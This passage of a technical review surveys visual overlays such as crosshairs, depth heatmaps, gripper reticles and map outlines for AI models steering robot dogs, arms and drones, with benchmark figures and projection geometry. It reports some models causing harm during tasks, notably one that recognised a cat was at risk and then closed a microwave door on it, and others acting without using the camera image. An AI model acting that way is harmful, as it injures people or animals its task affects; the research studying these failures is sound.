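Berman and colleagues also had Opus 4.6 steer a real Go2 around an office, with the green crosshair on the robot's camera view. As the robot walked down a hallway at a slight angle, the model wrote in its reasoning that the hallway was drifting to the left of the crosshair. It concluded that it was probably facing too far right and corrected its course.

In another run, the model recognised a small trash can and confidently stated that it was safe to proceed because the can was to the left of the crosshair. But the can was directly in front of the robot dog, which walked into it, caught a leg and dragged the can for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot.

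A crosshair is better suited to the hallway problem than to the trash can, because the direction of a hallway is an angle. If the camera points φ degrees too far right, the far end of a long, straight hallway appears f × tan φ pixels left of the centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 320, a 5° error moves it 28 pixels, whatever the length of the hallway. The crosshair marks the point where the error is zero, so the model only has to steer until the end of the hallway reaches it.

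Whether the dog will hit a can depends on the can's sideways distance and the width of the dog. Suppose that the can is 1 metre ahead, that its nearer edge is 8 centimetres to the left of the centre line, and that the dog extends 15 centimetres to each side. The edge appears at

u = fx/z = 320 × 0.08/1 ≈ 26 pixels

to the left of the crosshair. The whole can is therefore left of the mark, but it overlaps the dog's path by 7 centimetres. To be out of the way, its edge would have to be more than 320 × 0.15/1 = 48 pixels from the crosshair.

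The necessary gap changes with distance, as the table shows for a dog that walks straight ahead.

| Distance to the can | Can's nearer edge, pixels left of the crosshair | Edge of the dog's path, pixels left of the crosshair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 13 | 24 |
| 1 m | 26 | 48 |
| 0.5 m | 51 | 96 |

As the dog approaches, the can moves further from the crosshair in the image, so a model that judges safety by that gap will become more confident just before the collision. The edge of the dog's path moves outward at the same rate, but it isn't marked on the image.

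Software could draw the edges of the dog's path on the camera image. If the camera is level and 30 centimetres above a flat floor, a point on the floor z metres ahead appears 320 × 0.3/z pixels below the crosshair, and the edges of the path appear 320 × 0.15/z pixels to either side. The second distance is always half the first, so the edges form two straight lines that run down from the crosshair and move half a pixel outward for each pixel down. At 1 metre, the floor is 96 pixels below the crosshair and the lines are 48 pixels to either side, with the nearer edge of the can between them. Reversing cameras in cars show similar guide lines. None of the four aids included such lines, though the third-person camera does show the dog's body next to its surroundings.

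A crosshair also marks where the camera points, which matches the direction of travel only when the dog walks straight ahead. If the model adds a sideways speed of 0.1 metres per second to a forward speed of 0.5, the dog will head for a point 64 pixels to one side of the crosshair.

These numbers are illustrative, since Berman and colleagues do not give the can's measurements. The model may have made an ordinary localization error by misjudging which side of the crosshair the can was on. If it judged the side correctly, its mistake was to treat "left of the mark" as "out of the way". A better view of the can would not fix that, but knowing the dog's width might. The obstacle course in the simulated tasks tests this kind of knowledge.

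Both runs are anecdotes. The researchers could not do many trials on the physical robot, and they describe no matching runs without the crosshair. The model's reasoning shows that it used the crosshair, but the model might have corrected its course in the hallway anyway. The simulated trials are better evidence. Their neutral result could mean that the crosshair helps about as often as it misleads, or that it rarely changes what the models do.

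Other failures on the physical dog had little to do with where an object was in the picture. No model completed a loop of the office hallways, whatever help the researchers gave it. Some models walked past the opening to the next corridor. Others wrongly concluded that they had already turned into it, a mistake that a heading in degrees might have exposed. When the task was to find the blue X, Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, ran the robot at the table's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped it. A crosshair might not have prevented this, because it could have been centred on the reflection.

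### Distance as a colour and as a limit

The researchers also tested the depth heatmap on the physical dog. A computer-vision program estimated distances from the camera picture, and the researchers blended the resulting colours into the view. In its reasoning, Opus 4.6 often linked these colours to objects that were close or in the way. But at a turn in a corridor with plants and a water cooler, it ignored the depth information and steered toward the obstacles instead of the open space.

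Blending may have made the colours hard to read, because each pixel mixes the colour for distance with the colour of the object. If pure blue stands for "far" and contributes 40% of each pixel, a distant white wall appears pale blue (RGB 153, 153, 255), while an equally distant dark green leaf (30, 60, 30) appears dark navy (18, 36, 120). A busy scene contains many such combinations of distance and object colour.

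The program also had no depth sensor, so its heatmap mostly showed information from the camera picture in another form, along with what the program had learned in training.

Gorpynich (2026), in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, used estimated distances without relying on the model to interpret them. His hobby drone has a camera but no obstacle sensor, and a depth program estimates distances in metres from each picture. Claude proposes moves, and other software rejects any that would end less than 0.35 metres from a detected object, even if Claude has judged the object to be out of the way. If a trash can is 1 metre ahead, the software allows a move of 50 centimetres, which would end about half a metre from the can, but refuses a move of 80 centimetres.

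This is one developer's project, with no count of successes and failures, and the check depends on the depth program detecting the obstacle. It is also slow, taking about 9 seconds per step, including 5.6 for Claude to decide.

### Drone-Bench

*Project Pilot*, Anthropic's other recent drone work, describes Drone-Bench, a benchmark by the company Andon Labs in which models write software to find and follow a person in an office. Its five parts are building a 3D model of the office from videos, locating the drone on a map, flying between rooms, detecting the person, and following them. Andon Labs tested 15 models on simulated versions of these tasks and compared them with programs its staff had written with the help of coding agents, but it did not compare overlays.

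The demonstration video shows a green box around the person. The detection program outputs the box as coordinates, which the following program uses to steer. The software calculates how far the person is from the centre of the picture, whereas a model using a crosshair would judge this by eye. For example, if the centre of the box is 80 pixels to the right of the picture's centre and f is again 320, the person is arctan(80/320) ≈ 14° to the right. A program can turn the drone by that angle and back away if the box grows.

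Claude Fable 5, the best of the 15 models, used the same kind of geometry to work out the tilt of the drone's camera. Parallel lines on a floor seem to meet at a vanishing point, whose height in the picture depends on the tilt. Fable 5 traced the grout lines between the floor tiles in a video, found where they met, and estimated the tilt to within four degrees. With f = 320, four degrees is about 22 pixels near the centre of the picture.

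In its best runs, Fable 5 matched or beat Andon Labs' programs on every part except building the model of the office, where it reached about 47% of their performance. Averaged over ten runs, it matched them on only three of the five parts. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than Andon Labs' program did, but it could not fly between rooms by itself. Errors in its model of the office led to errors in locating the drone and planning its path, and it flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The tests covered one floor plan, with slow drones and few people.

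### Newer models

The third-person camera slightly lowered Opus 4.6's score but raised the scores of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so the July results may not hold for the stronger models that followed.

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can control a robot arm by specifying the exact positions its gripper should move to. Astra briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models trained specifically for robots, although it pauses for seconds between movements. A cursor may be less useful to a model that can already specify positions this way.

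Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid, allowed them five practice runs per task, and let them write their own code. In the navigation task, every model reached the goal in every scored run without moving any of the packages on the floor. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best overall score, 71.0 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5.

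The setting and the robot differ from those in the July experiments, so the clean navigation runs do not show that a newer model would have avoided the trash can. In December, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) still reported that five recent Claude models often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the results do not show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

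## Overlays that models are trained to read: robot reticles and drone landmarks

In 2024 vision-language models could not reliably give a robot's next movement in numbers, but they could choose from a set of options. *PIVOT* (Nasiriany, Xia and colleagues, 2024) therefore drew possible movements on the robot's camera image as numbered arrows. GPT-4V, which had no robot training, picked the most promising ones. The software then drew new arrows clustered around those movements, and GPT-4V chose again. If it chose arrows pointing 10° and 30° to the left, for example, the next set would centre on about 20°. After the last round, the robot carried out the best movement.

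On four navigation tasks, such as going to a bench without hitting an obstacle, the robot succeeded 38% of the time on average when GPT-4V answered once and 50% after three rounds. Running a single round three times in parallel and combining the answers gave 81%, while using parallel calls with three rounds gave 75%. Every task's score is a multiple of 25%, so there were probably about four attempts per task, too few to rank these versions.

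Twenty arrows gave better first answers than ten, but worse later ones because they crowded around the target and hid it. Colours and label sizes showed whether an arrow led forward or backward, but no model the researchers tried could use this reliably. GPT-4V also sometimes reasoned sensibly and then named the wrong arrow, much as it had with numbered boxes on web pages.

Nasiriany and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Gemini model to choose arrows. They scored its choices and GPT-4V's by the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and the movement in a human demonstration. The score is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Between the first and third rounds, the fine-tuned model's score rose from 0.53 to 0.65, while GPT-4V's fell from 0.57 to 0.54.

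Newer models need such a menu less. In *See, Point, Fly*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a model with no task-specific training name the pixel that a drone should fly toward and how far to go. The drone succeeded in 93.9% of 115 simulated trials, compared with 28.7% for the researchers' own version of PIVOT. Later robot overlays mostly add information that the camera image lacks, and their developers train the model on marked images.

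### A reticle that shows where the gripper points

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. To lift a cup by its handle, it has to judge where the gripper is relative to the handle, which is hard to tell from a flat picture. Dai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AimBot*, used software to draw this relationship on the images. The robot's joint sensors give the position and direction of the gripper, and calibration gives the position and direction of each camera. For a point p in the robot's coordinates, the software first works out where the point lies from the camera's viewpoint:

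(x, y, z) = Rp + t

R and t are the rotation and the shift between the two coordinate systems. The point then appears at pixel

u = fx/z + a, v = fy/z + b

where f is again the focal length in pixels and (a, b) is the centre of the image. Suppose that the point is 10 centimetres to the right of the camera's axis, 5 centimetres below it and 50 centimetres ahead. In an image of 256 × 256 pixels with f = 200, u is 200 × 0.10/0.50 + 128 = 168 and v is 200 × 0.05/0.50 + 128 = 148.

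To find what the gripper is pointing at, the software moves in small steps from the gripper along the direction it points. It projects each point into the image and compares the point's z with the distance a depth camera measures at that pixel. If the camera measures 62 centimetres at (168, 148), the point at 50 centimetres is still in free air, so the software takes another step. It stops at the first point that is no longer in front of a surface.

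On images from fixed cameras, the software draws a line from the gripper to the stopping point. On the image from the wrist camera, it draws a crosshair there. This crosshair moves as the distance to the surface changes, unlike the one on Anthropic's robot dog, which stayed at the centre of the picture and made little difference to untrained models. If the wrist camera sits 4 centimetres to one side of the gripper and points the same way, the crosshair is 20 pixels from the centre when the surface is 40 centimetres away and 80 pixels when it is 10 centimetres away. The crosshair's arms grow longer as the surface gets closer, and its colour shows whether the gripper is open.

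Dai and colleagues fine-tuned three VLAs with and without the overlay. The table shows the models' success rates on LIBERO, the simulated tasks that Anthropic adapted for its robot arm, and on real tasks such as putting bread in a toaster. LIBERO-Long contains the longest tasks.

| Base model | LIBERO average (%) | LIBERO-Long (%) | Real robot (successes in 50 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.8 → 95.0 | 87.5 → 91.2 | 21 → 36 |
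| π₀-FAST | 92.1 → 93.7 | 81.6 → 87.1 | 42 → 47 |
| π₀ | 94.2 → 95.9 | 85.2 → 91.0 | 27 → 43 |

The simulated averages had little room to rise. On the real robot, the gains for OpenVLA-OFT and π₀ are too large to attribute to chance, while the five extra successes for π₀-FAST could be luck. The remaining failures suggest that the overlay helped with position. Across the three models, failures from grasping in the wrong place fell from 22 to 7 and those from releasing in the wrong place fell from 18 to 7, while failures unrelated to alignment fell only from 11 to 7.

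### New information or a better presentation

AimBot's overlay shows the gripper's position, which a VLA normally receives as a list of numbers, and some depth information, which it normally does not. With neither the numbers nor the overlay, π₀ completed 83.2% of the LIBERO-Long tasks. The numbers alone raised this to 85.2%, the overlay alone to 88.0%, and both together to 91.0%. In the comparison between the numbers and the overlay, the overlay had the advantage of including depth.

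Depth information alone doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers gave π₀ full depth images as three extra greyscale pictures, it succeeded in 32 of the 50 real trials, compared with 43 with the overlay. They attribute the difference to noise in the depth readings, which matters less when software uses the readings only to decide where a line should stop. The simulated cursor on Anthropic's robot arm had a similar advantage over a depth map.

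*Visible Touch* (Dogan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers clearer evidence that presentation matters. Its software draws touch-sensor readings as arrows on the robot's fingers, which often hide contact from the camera. On LIBERO with two cameras, the arrows raised a robot model's success rate by 15.7 percentage points. Adding a numerical summary of the contact forces to the model's input instead of drawing arrows lowered the rate by 5.7 points. Because the numbers only summarised the forces, the two versions did not contain exactly the same information.

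Arrows drawn on the gripper's fingers gave 92.5%, and two bars at fixed places in the picture, whose height showed how hard each finger was pressing, gave 91.0%. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from knowing when and how firmly the gripper had touched something, rather than from where the arrows were drawn. With the arrows, a VLA called π₀.₅ also gained about 30 points on four tasks on real robots.

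The style of the marks matters even after training. Dai and colleagues tried fixing the length of the arms on AimBot's crosshair, shrinking the crosshair, and replacing it with a bullseye. With each change, π₀ averaged between 93.3% and 93.8% on LIBERO, slightly less than the 94.2% it scored with no overlay, though all three versions beat no overlay on LIBERO-Long. The researchers chose the default design because it did best in this comparison, so its gain in simulation is probably a little inflated.

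### Drawing directions and targets

Knowing where the gripper points doesn't tell a VLA which command will move it toward the cup. Most VLAs command movements along the x, y and z axes of the robot's base, and the same command looks different from each camera. In the wrist camera's view, it even changes as the wrist turns. Jang, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AxisGuide*, a paper from the Robotics: Science and Systems conference, therefore draw the three axes as coloured arrows starting at the gripper. If Π is the projection from a point in space to a pixel, the arrow for axis k points along

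Π(p + δeₖ) − Π(p)

where p is the gripper's position, eₖ the direction of the axis and δ a small distance. The software needs the camera's calibration but no depth. It scales all three arrows to the same length, so they show only direction.

The researchers tested this on picking up a bowl from places absent from the training data. A small VLA called SmolVLA succeeded in 52.4% of 210 simulated trials. Its success rate was the same with AimBot's overlay but rose to 65.7% with the axes. On a real robot picking up a pear, the axes raised another model's success rate from 30% to 50%. AimBot's result was measured by a competing team on a single task, but it suggests that a reticle can show a model that its aim is off without helping it choose the correction.

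Jang and colleagues put the arrows in separate image channels so that they can't cover anything in the photograph. On another task, the success rate was 88.0% with this method, 84.0% with arrows drawn directly on the picture, and 74.7% with no arrows. The difference between the two arrow methods is only three trials out of 75. Separate channels require a change to the model's first layer, so they don't work with a model that developers can reach only through an API.

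An overlay can also mark the target itself. *VP-VLA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to break an instruction into steps and name the object and destination for each. A segmentation program finds them, and software draws a crosshair on the object and a box around the destination. A vision-language-action model receives both the marked image and the original and moves the arm. Whenever the gripper opens or closes, the vision-language model checks which step comes next, and the marks can move, for example from a bottle to the cabinet door.

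In one real-robot test, VP-VLA and a similar VLA without marks had to place an egg in a named cell of a carton, such as "line 2, column 4". VP-VLA scored 91.25% for cells in its training data, and the VLA without marks scored 70.63%. But a person drew a box around the correct cell for VP-VLA, while the other model had to work out the cell from the words. The scores include half credit for a neighbouring cell and a quarter for a diagonal one. The result shows that a trained VLA follows a correct box well, but not that the system can find the cell.

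In the other tests the marks were generated automatically, and the gains in simulation were smaller. VP-VLA completed 53.8% of simulated kitchen tasks in RoboCasa, compared with 48.8% without marks. In SimplerEnv, another simulator, it completed 58.3%, compared with 50.0%. The gain was much larger with real eggs in colours that were not in the training data. VP-VLA picked up the right egg 75.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the VLA without marks.

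These gains depended on training the VLA to output the coordinates of the crosshair and the box, as well as choose a movement, at certain moments in the training recordings. Without this extra task, VP-VLA's score in RoboCasa was 49.4%, hardly better than with no marks. Replacing the crosshair with a dot lowered the score to 47.3%.

*Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies (2026)* uses the same division of labour for tasks such as threading a cable through a loop. Because similar images can require different movements in these tasks, a vision-language model predicts waypoints and software draws them for a VLA trained to follow them.

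### Landmarks on a drone's view

A drone receives the instruction to find "a dark red vehicle parked along Grafton Street across from a dark blue car". Its navigation program, HETT, passes within 8 metres of the car but stops 23 metres away, just too far to count as a success. The car is still in view, but a standard detection program searching the final picture for a dark red vehicle picks one in a nearby parking lot.

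*Reaching Is Not Finding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce a common failure in CityNav, a benchmark built from scans of two English cities. The drone must stop within 20 metres of the described object. In two thirds of HETT's failures, the object was still in the drone's final view. To test whether HETT used the object's description at all, the researchers replaced it with the description of a different object near the same landmarks, for example changing "building" to "parking lot". The new object was about 40 metres from the old one, but HETT's stopping point typically moved only 4 metres because HETT had learned to fly to the landmarks.

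The proposed remedy, MAP-VP, takes over after the drone stops. The camera's view covers 100 × 100 metres of ground, at 10 pixels per metre. Software takes the outlines of the named streets and buildings from OpenStreetMap, a public map, and draws them on the view in yellow with their names. Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, reads the picture and the instruction and draws a box around the target. The drone then flies to the centre of the box. In the example, the outline of Grafton Street was enough for the model to find the right car.

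The researchers fine-tuned this model on 60,000 views that software generated from the benchmark's training data. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same views without the outlines, and compared both with the original model at the points where HETT had stopped. The table shows the success rate over 5,281 test flights.

| Model | No landmarks drawn | Landmarks drawn | Gain from drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
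| Untrained | 36.9 | 39.1 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 43.5 | 51.3 | 7.8 |

If the two changes simply added up, drawing and fine-tuning together would give about 45.7%, which is 43.5 plus 2.2. The actual figure is 51.3%. The difference is the interaction:

(51.30 − 43.53) − (39.06 − 36.91) ≈ 5.6 points

The 95% confidence interval is 4.0 to 7.2 points, and the result on a separate validation set was 4.2 points. Fine-tuning therefore more than tripled the benefit of the landmarks.

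HETT alone succeeded in 25.9% of the flights, so the full gain was 25.4 points. The largest part, 11.0 points, came from having a model look at the final view, without fine-tuning or drawn landmarks. Fine-tuning alone added 6.6 points, drawing landmarks alone added 2.2, and combining the two added a further 5.6.

Li and colleagues point out that HETT already receives the same map outlines, so MAP-VP has no information that HETT lacks. But the vision-language model gets no map without the drawing, so the 7.8 points measure the combined value of having the map and drawing it. Giving the model the landmarks' coordinates as text would help separate the two effects.

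The final version of MAP-VP lets the drone climb and look again if the model outputs that the target isn't visible. This version raised HETT's success rate to 54.6% and also helped the other five navigation methods tested. A simple rule that flies the drone to the middle of the named landmarks did best of the six, rising from 40.2% to 61.4%. MAP-VP can help only if the drone stops near enough to the target. It found the target about 80% of the time when the drone had stopped within 20 metres, 55% of the time at 30 to 50 metres, and never beyond 75 metres.

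### When a model takes a mark for the answer

Drawing the landmarks made the untrained model more likely to choose one, raising the share of its boxes centred on a landmark from 17.4% to 23.1%. To test this tendency directly, Li and colleagues added one unnamed yellow box to each view. A box around the true target raised the untrained model's success rate from 46.7% to 65.6%, and a box around a similar but wrong object lowered it from 38.2% to 31.2%. The starting rates differ because each test uses only the flights where such a box was possible. The fine-tuned model's success rate changed by less than one percentage point in each test.

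The researchers attribute this to the usual role of marks, which is to show what the question is about or what the possible answers are, as with a red circle on a bird's beak or the numbers in Set-of-Mark. On the drone's view, a yellow outline is only a reference point, and the answer lies nearby. Adding a sentence to explain that the outlines were references and not the target raised success by only 0.8 points, but the share of boxes on landmarks also grew slightly, to 24.3%.

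Measurements of attention fit this account. With the outlines drawn, 27% of the image attention from the words of a landmark's name fell inside its outline, compared with 13% without the drawing. This was true with and without fine-tuning, so the model could already connect the name with the outline before fine-tuning. It was worse at the next step, from the landmark to the target. When the model began its answer, it gave the true target more attention than any similar object in 24% of views, and fine-tuning raised this to 34%.

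Giving the model candidates to choose from did not solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues had the model choose among about ten numbered objects, as in Set-of-Mark, it picked the target only 34% to 41% of the time even when the target was among them. Fine-tuned MAP-VP still failed on 29% of the flights with the target fully in view. In more than half of these failures, the outline led the model to the right landmark, but it chose a similar object on or beside the landmark, such as another car on the same street.

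AimBot's marks also need interpretation, since the crosshair shows where the gripper points and the cup may be elsewhere. Dai and colleagues did not measure how much training helped models read the crosshair, because they trained all their VLAs on the robot tasks and tested the overlay only on VLAs trained with it. VP-VLA's crosshair is on the target itself, so a model can correctly take the mark's position as the target's. A model trained on one of these overlays could therefore misread another that looks similar.

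### Wrong calibration, wrong maps and wrong targets

A model trained to rely on marks may do badly when the marks are wrong. The table compares the results of researchers who tested this. The last column shows separate models trained without marks. All figures are percentages of trials that succeeded.

| Overlay | Error | Correct marks | Wrong marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AimBot, LIBERO-Long | Random positions, in training and testing | 91.0 | 77.4 | 85.2 |
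| AxisGuide, unseen positions | Camera position off by 3 cm and angle by 6°, in testing only | 65.7 | 63.3 | 52.4 |
| Drone landmarks | All outlines moved by 40 m, in testing only | 51.3 | 34.2 | 43.5 |

AimBot's result shows that the position of the marks matters, since random marks were worse than none. But π₀ had also trained with the random marks and could have learned that they were useless. The test doesn't show what a VLA trained on correct marks would do if its camera were later knocked out of place. With the wrist camera from the earlier example, an error of 2° would move the crosshair by 200 × tan 2° ≈ 7 pixels, or 1.4 centimetres on a surface 40 centimetres away, which might be enough to miss the handle of a cup.

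AxisGuide was much less sensitive to calibration errors. Its lowest score under any combination of shifts and rotations was 61.4%, well above the score without arrows. This is probably because its arrows show only directions. If an arrow is 6° off, a movement of 10 centimetres ends about 1 centimetre to the side, which the robot can correct after the next picture.

Drawing the robot's position on the image could also make some faults worse. *LIBERO-RIG (2026)* tested VLAs without overlays and found that errors in the arm's reported position hardly changed their success rate (93.1% with the errors, 93.2% without). These VLAs seem to rely on the images and make little use of the reported position. With an overlay like AimBot's, the same errors would move the marks on the image, and a VLA trained to read them is more likely to act on the errors. *LIBERO-RIG* also found that training VLAs on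 varied camera views did not protect them against faults that leave the image unchanged.

In the drone tests, moving the landmark outlines by 40 metres made the fine-tuned model score below the 36.9% that the untrained model reached with no landmarks. In an example from Li and colleagues, the model's box moved with the outline, although the target was still visible in its old place. Swapping the landmarks' names lowered the score by 6.1 points. Both results show that the model relies heavily on the marks, but 40 metres is almost half the width of the view, and the researchers tested no smaller shifts. An ordinary positioning error of a few metres could still move a street's outline onto the wrong row of parked cars.

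Errors in CityNav's landmark lists give some idea of how a faulty list affects performance. In the original version of the benchmark, 437 of the 5,311 test flights have no matched landmark, and some misspelled names lead to distant places on the map. The rule that flies to the middle of the landmarks, combined with MAP-VP, succeeded in 49.4% of flights with the original lists and 61.4% with corrected ones. Much of this loss occurs because the rule flies to the wrong place when the list is wrong.

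The published ablations of VP-VLA vary the shape of the marks, how they reach the VLA, and the training, but none puts a mark on the wrong object. This gap matters because the system places its marks using predictions from two other models. If the planner names the wrong egg or the segmentation program outlines the wrong one, the VLA will receive a clear crosshair on that egg and has been trained to go to it.

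A model trained with marks may also perform worse if the drawing software fails and the marks are missing. The table's last column doesn't measure this risk, because it comes from models that never trained with marks. SelfMark, which makes its own marks, lost up to 37 points when researchers removed them. A drone or robot arm that depends on an overlay needs to be tested without one before anyone relies on the system.

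## What annotated images mean for supervising embodied agents

A person or program supervising a robot can usually see what it does and read the model's reasons, but neither shows whether the model's decisions depend on the camera image. De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* that good driving is weak evidence that they do. On a simulated highway, a program that always chose to slow down covered 514 metres per run on average and crashed in 3% of runs. A scripted controller that knew the other cars' positions covered 444 metres and crashed in 37.5%. The scripted controller was a poor driver, but the comparison shows that a model could score well without using the image.

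### Testing whether actions depend on the picture

The researchers gave five zero-shot models 144 overhead pictures of the highway and asked for one of five actions: STOP, SLOW, STRAIGHT, LEFT or RIGHT. For each picture, each model answered the same prompt under eight conditions: the original, the original again, a plain grey image, random coloured pixels, another picture from the same traffic scenario, one from a different scenario, no image, and the original mirrored so that the left and right lanes swapped.

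One measure, IDI, is the share of pictures on which the action changes when a grey image replaces the original. A model that answers partly at random would also change its action, so the researchers subtract s, the share on which it changes when the model simply receives the same picture twice:

adjusted IDI = IDI − s

Kimi K3 changed its action on 77.1% of pictures when they turned grey and on 79.2% when they stayed the same. The difference gives an adjusted score of −0.021, so the 77.1% is not evidence that the model relied heavily on the image.

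Cramér's V measures how strongly the version of the picture predicts the action, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. MiniCPM-V-4.5 had the highest V of the five, at 0.71, because it chose SLOW on 142 of the 144 original pictures and STOP whenever the image was grey, random or missing. It could tell whether the picture showed a road, but it hardly reacted to the traffic.

A third measure, the mutual information between the action and the distance to the car ahead, therefore uses only the original pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.408 bits. Its actions (57 STOP, 37 SLOW and 50 LEFT) have an entropy of about 1.56 bits, which is the highest score possible for them, so distance accounts for roughly a quarter of their variation.

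| Model | Action changes on the same picture (%) | Action changes on a grey image (%) | Information about distance (bits) | Left and right swapped in mirrored pictures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1 | 60.4 | 0.408 | 0 of 50 | Uses distance |
| Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | 12.5 | 77.8 | 0.198 | 0 of 13 | Uses distance, coarsely |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.028 | No left or right actions | Registers only that there is an image |
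| Kimi K2.6 | 41.0 | 99.3 | 0.106 | 0 of 3 | Not scored, too many invalid answers |
| Kimi K3 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 0.122 | 9 of 40 | Inconsistent with itself |

This mirror test flips the whole scene, whereas SelfMark's flipped only the marks. A model that chose LEFT because the left lane was clear should now choose RIGHT. On the mirrored versions of the 50 pictures where Qwen had chosen LEFT, it chose SLOW 25 times, LEFT 24 times and STOP once. It never chose RIGHT on any version of any picture. The car ahead was typically 5 metres away when Qwen chose STOP, 27 metres away when it chose SLOW and 33 metres away when it chose LEFT, so LEFT apparently meant little more than "the road is clear". Kimi K3's nine swaps are no more than its random variation would produce.

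Varied actions are not evidence of grounding either. In a drone simulation, the small model SmolVLM had the most varied actions of four models, but the layout of the scene explained only 8% of the variation. Changing the prompt alone can also change how varied the actions are. Asking MiniCPM to think step by step increased the number of different actions it used from two to five, but this does not show that it followed the traffic any better. With a prompt that warned against repeating one action, Qwen's most common action rose from 37% to 93% of its answers.

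The pictures did contain the necessary information. A simple image-processing program measured the distance to the car ahead with an average error of 9 centimetres and always swapped left and right correctly. The researchers also gave six models, including MiniCPM-V-4.5 again, an enlarged view with a legend and a 10-metre ruler. Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B were fairly good at judging whether a car was close, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on close and distant cars) of about 86%. But even with the ruler, their distance estimates were off by 16 and 13 metres on average, and none of the six models swapped left and right more than 13.4% of the time.

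### Boxes around household hazards

A supervisor also has to notice which objects make an action dangerous. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 risks. It checks each risk at the step where it matters. If the task is to put an apple on a stained plate, the model must have the robot wipe the plate first. Wiping it afterwards would also leave a clean plate, but the apple would already have touched the stain. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of its tasks but only 33.8% safely.

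The researchers then compared plain images with three kinds of extra information. They measured safety awareness, the share of risks a model names before it starts planning. Bounding boxes for the visible objects raised awareness by 13.5 points on average, and from 47.8% to 65.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Captions the models wrote themselves lowered awareness for most models, including GPT-4o, probably because the captions left out the exact positions of objects.

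The third addition, a correct written description of the initial layout, helped models complete more tasks safely and take more of the precautions needed before a risky step. However, Lu and colleagues suspect that it gave away some of the answers. In one scenario, an oil bottle stands on a stove. A description of the layout would mention this, so the model would not have to notice it in the image. The boxes also came from the simulator, whereas a detection program on a real robot could miss the bottle.

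In *HomeGuard* (2026), Lu, Zhou and colleagues, several of whom had worked on IS-Bench, trained a safety model to find such regions itself. It receives a picture and an instruction and works in four steps:

1. It checks whether the instruction is malicious.
2. It draws a box around the object the robot will handle and describes its condition.
3. It draws a box around anything nearby that could make the action dangerous.
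4. It decides whether the action is safe, using the boxes and descriptions.

For instance, if the instruction is to pour a drink near a switched-on laptop, the cup is the object to handle and the laptop is the danger. Training rewarded the model for correct verdicts and for boxes that overlapped well with the true ones.

The researchers tested it on 512 dangerous scenes and 272 safe ones. A larger Qwen3-VL model judged whether the explanations matched the true risks.

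| Model | Dangerous scenes flagged (%) | Risk explained correctly (%) | Safe scenes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 66.7 | 33.1 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B given the true boxes | 84.7 | 52.0 | 22.8 |
| HomeGuard-4B | 90.0 | 63.7 | 22.0 |
| HomeGuard-8B | 91.0 | 74.9 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5 | 61.0 | 25.2 |

The second row shows how much it helps to know where to look. With the true boxes and no further training, the base model improved at flagging danger by 18 of the 23 points by which HomeGuard-4B outperformed it. But someone who already knew the danger chose those boxes, so the boxes supplied part of the answer.

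HomeGuard's 4-billion-parameter version performed worse when it was trained without rewards for accurate boxes. It still flagged 91.0% of dangerous scenes, but it explained only 51.0% of the risks correctly and flagged 42.4% of safe scenes. A test that counted only the dangers found would not have shown this decline.

HomeGuard's warnings also helped another model plan tasks in IS-Bench, raising the share it completed safely from 29.5% to 45.7%. HomeGuard works on single still images, so it cannot directly judge how quickly a person is approaching.

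A model that recognises a risk does not always act safely. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models control of a simulated arm in 91 dangerous household scenes. The camera image had pixel scales along two edges to help the models choose points. GPT-6 Astra judged 89.0% of the instructions risky when asked directly, but caused harm in 39.2% of runs when it controlled the arm. In one case it recognised that closing a microwave door could hurt a cat, then closed the door and hit the cat.

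In 48.7% of the harmful runs across all twelve models, the model's written thoughts never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The model mentioned but misperceived them in only 8.7%, so more precise coordinates would probably prevent few of these failures. A reminder in the prompt that the people and animals were living beings cut the share of harmful runs from 37.4% to 30.4%.

### A language model in charge of a VLA

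In a different arrangement, a robot policy proposes movements and a language model checks them. Berman and colleagues paired several language models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. At each step, MolmoAct proposed seven numbers for the arm's next movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace them.

On 40 familiar LIBERO tasks, with five trials each, every pair did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model at moving the arm directly, did worse here than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct too often, even when MolmoAct's proposal would have worked.

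The researchers then used three new tasks that MolmoAct had failed in every baseline trial. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 completed some of them, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share. These gains are uncertain because each model had only 36 trials.

A simple formula shows why the same supervisor can do harm on one set of tasks and good on another. Let v be the VLA's success rate alone, h the share of those successes that the supervisor spoils, and r the share of failures that it rescues. Then

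success together = v(1 − h) + (1 − v)r

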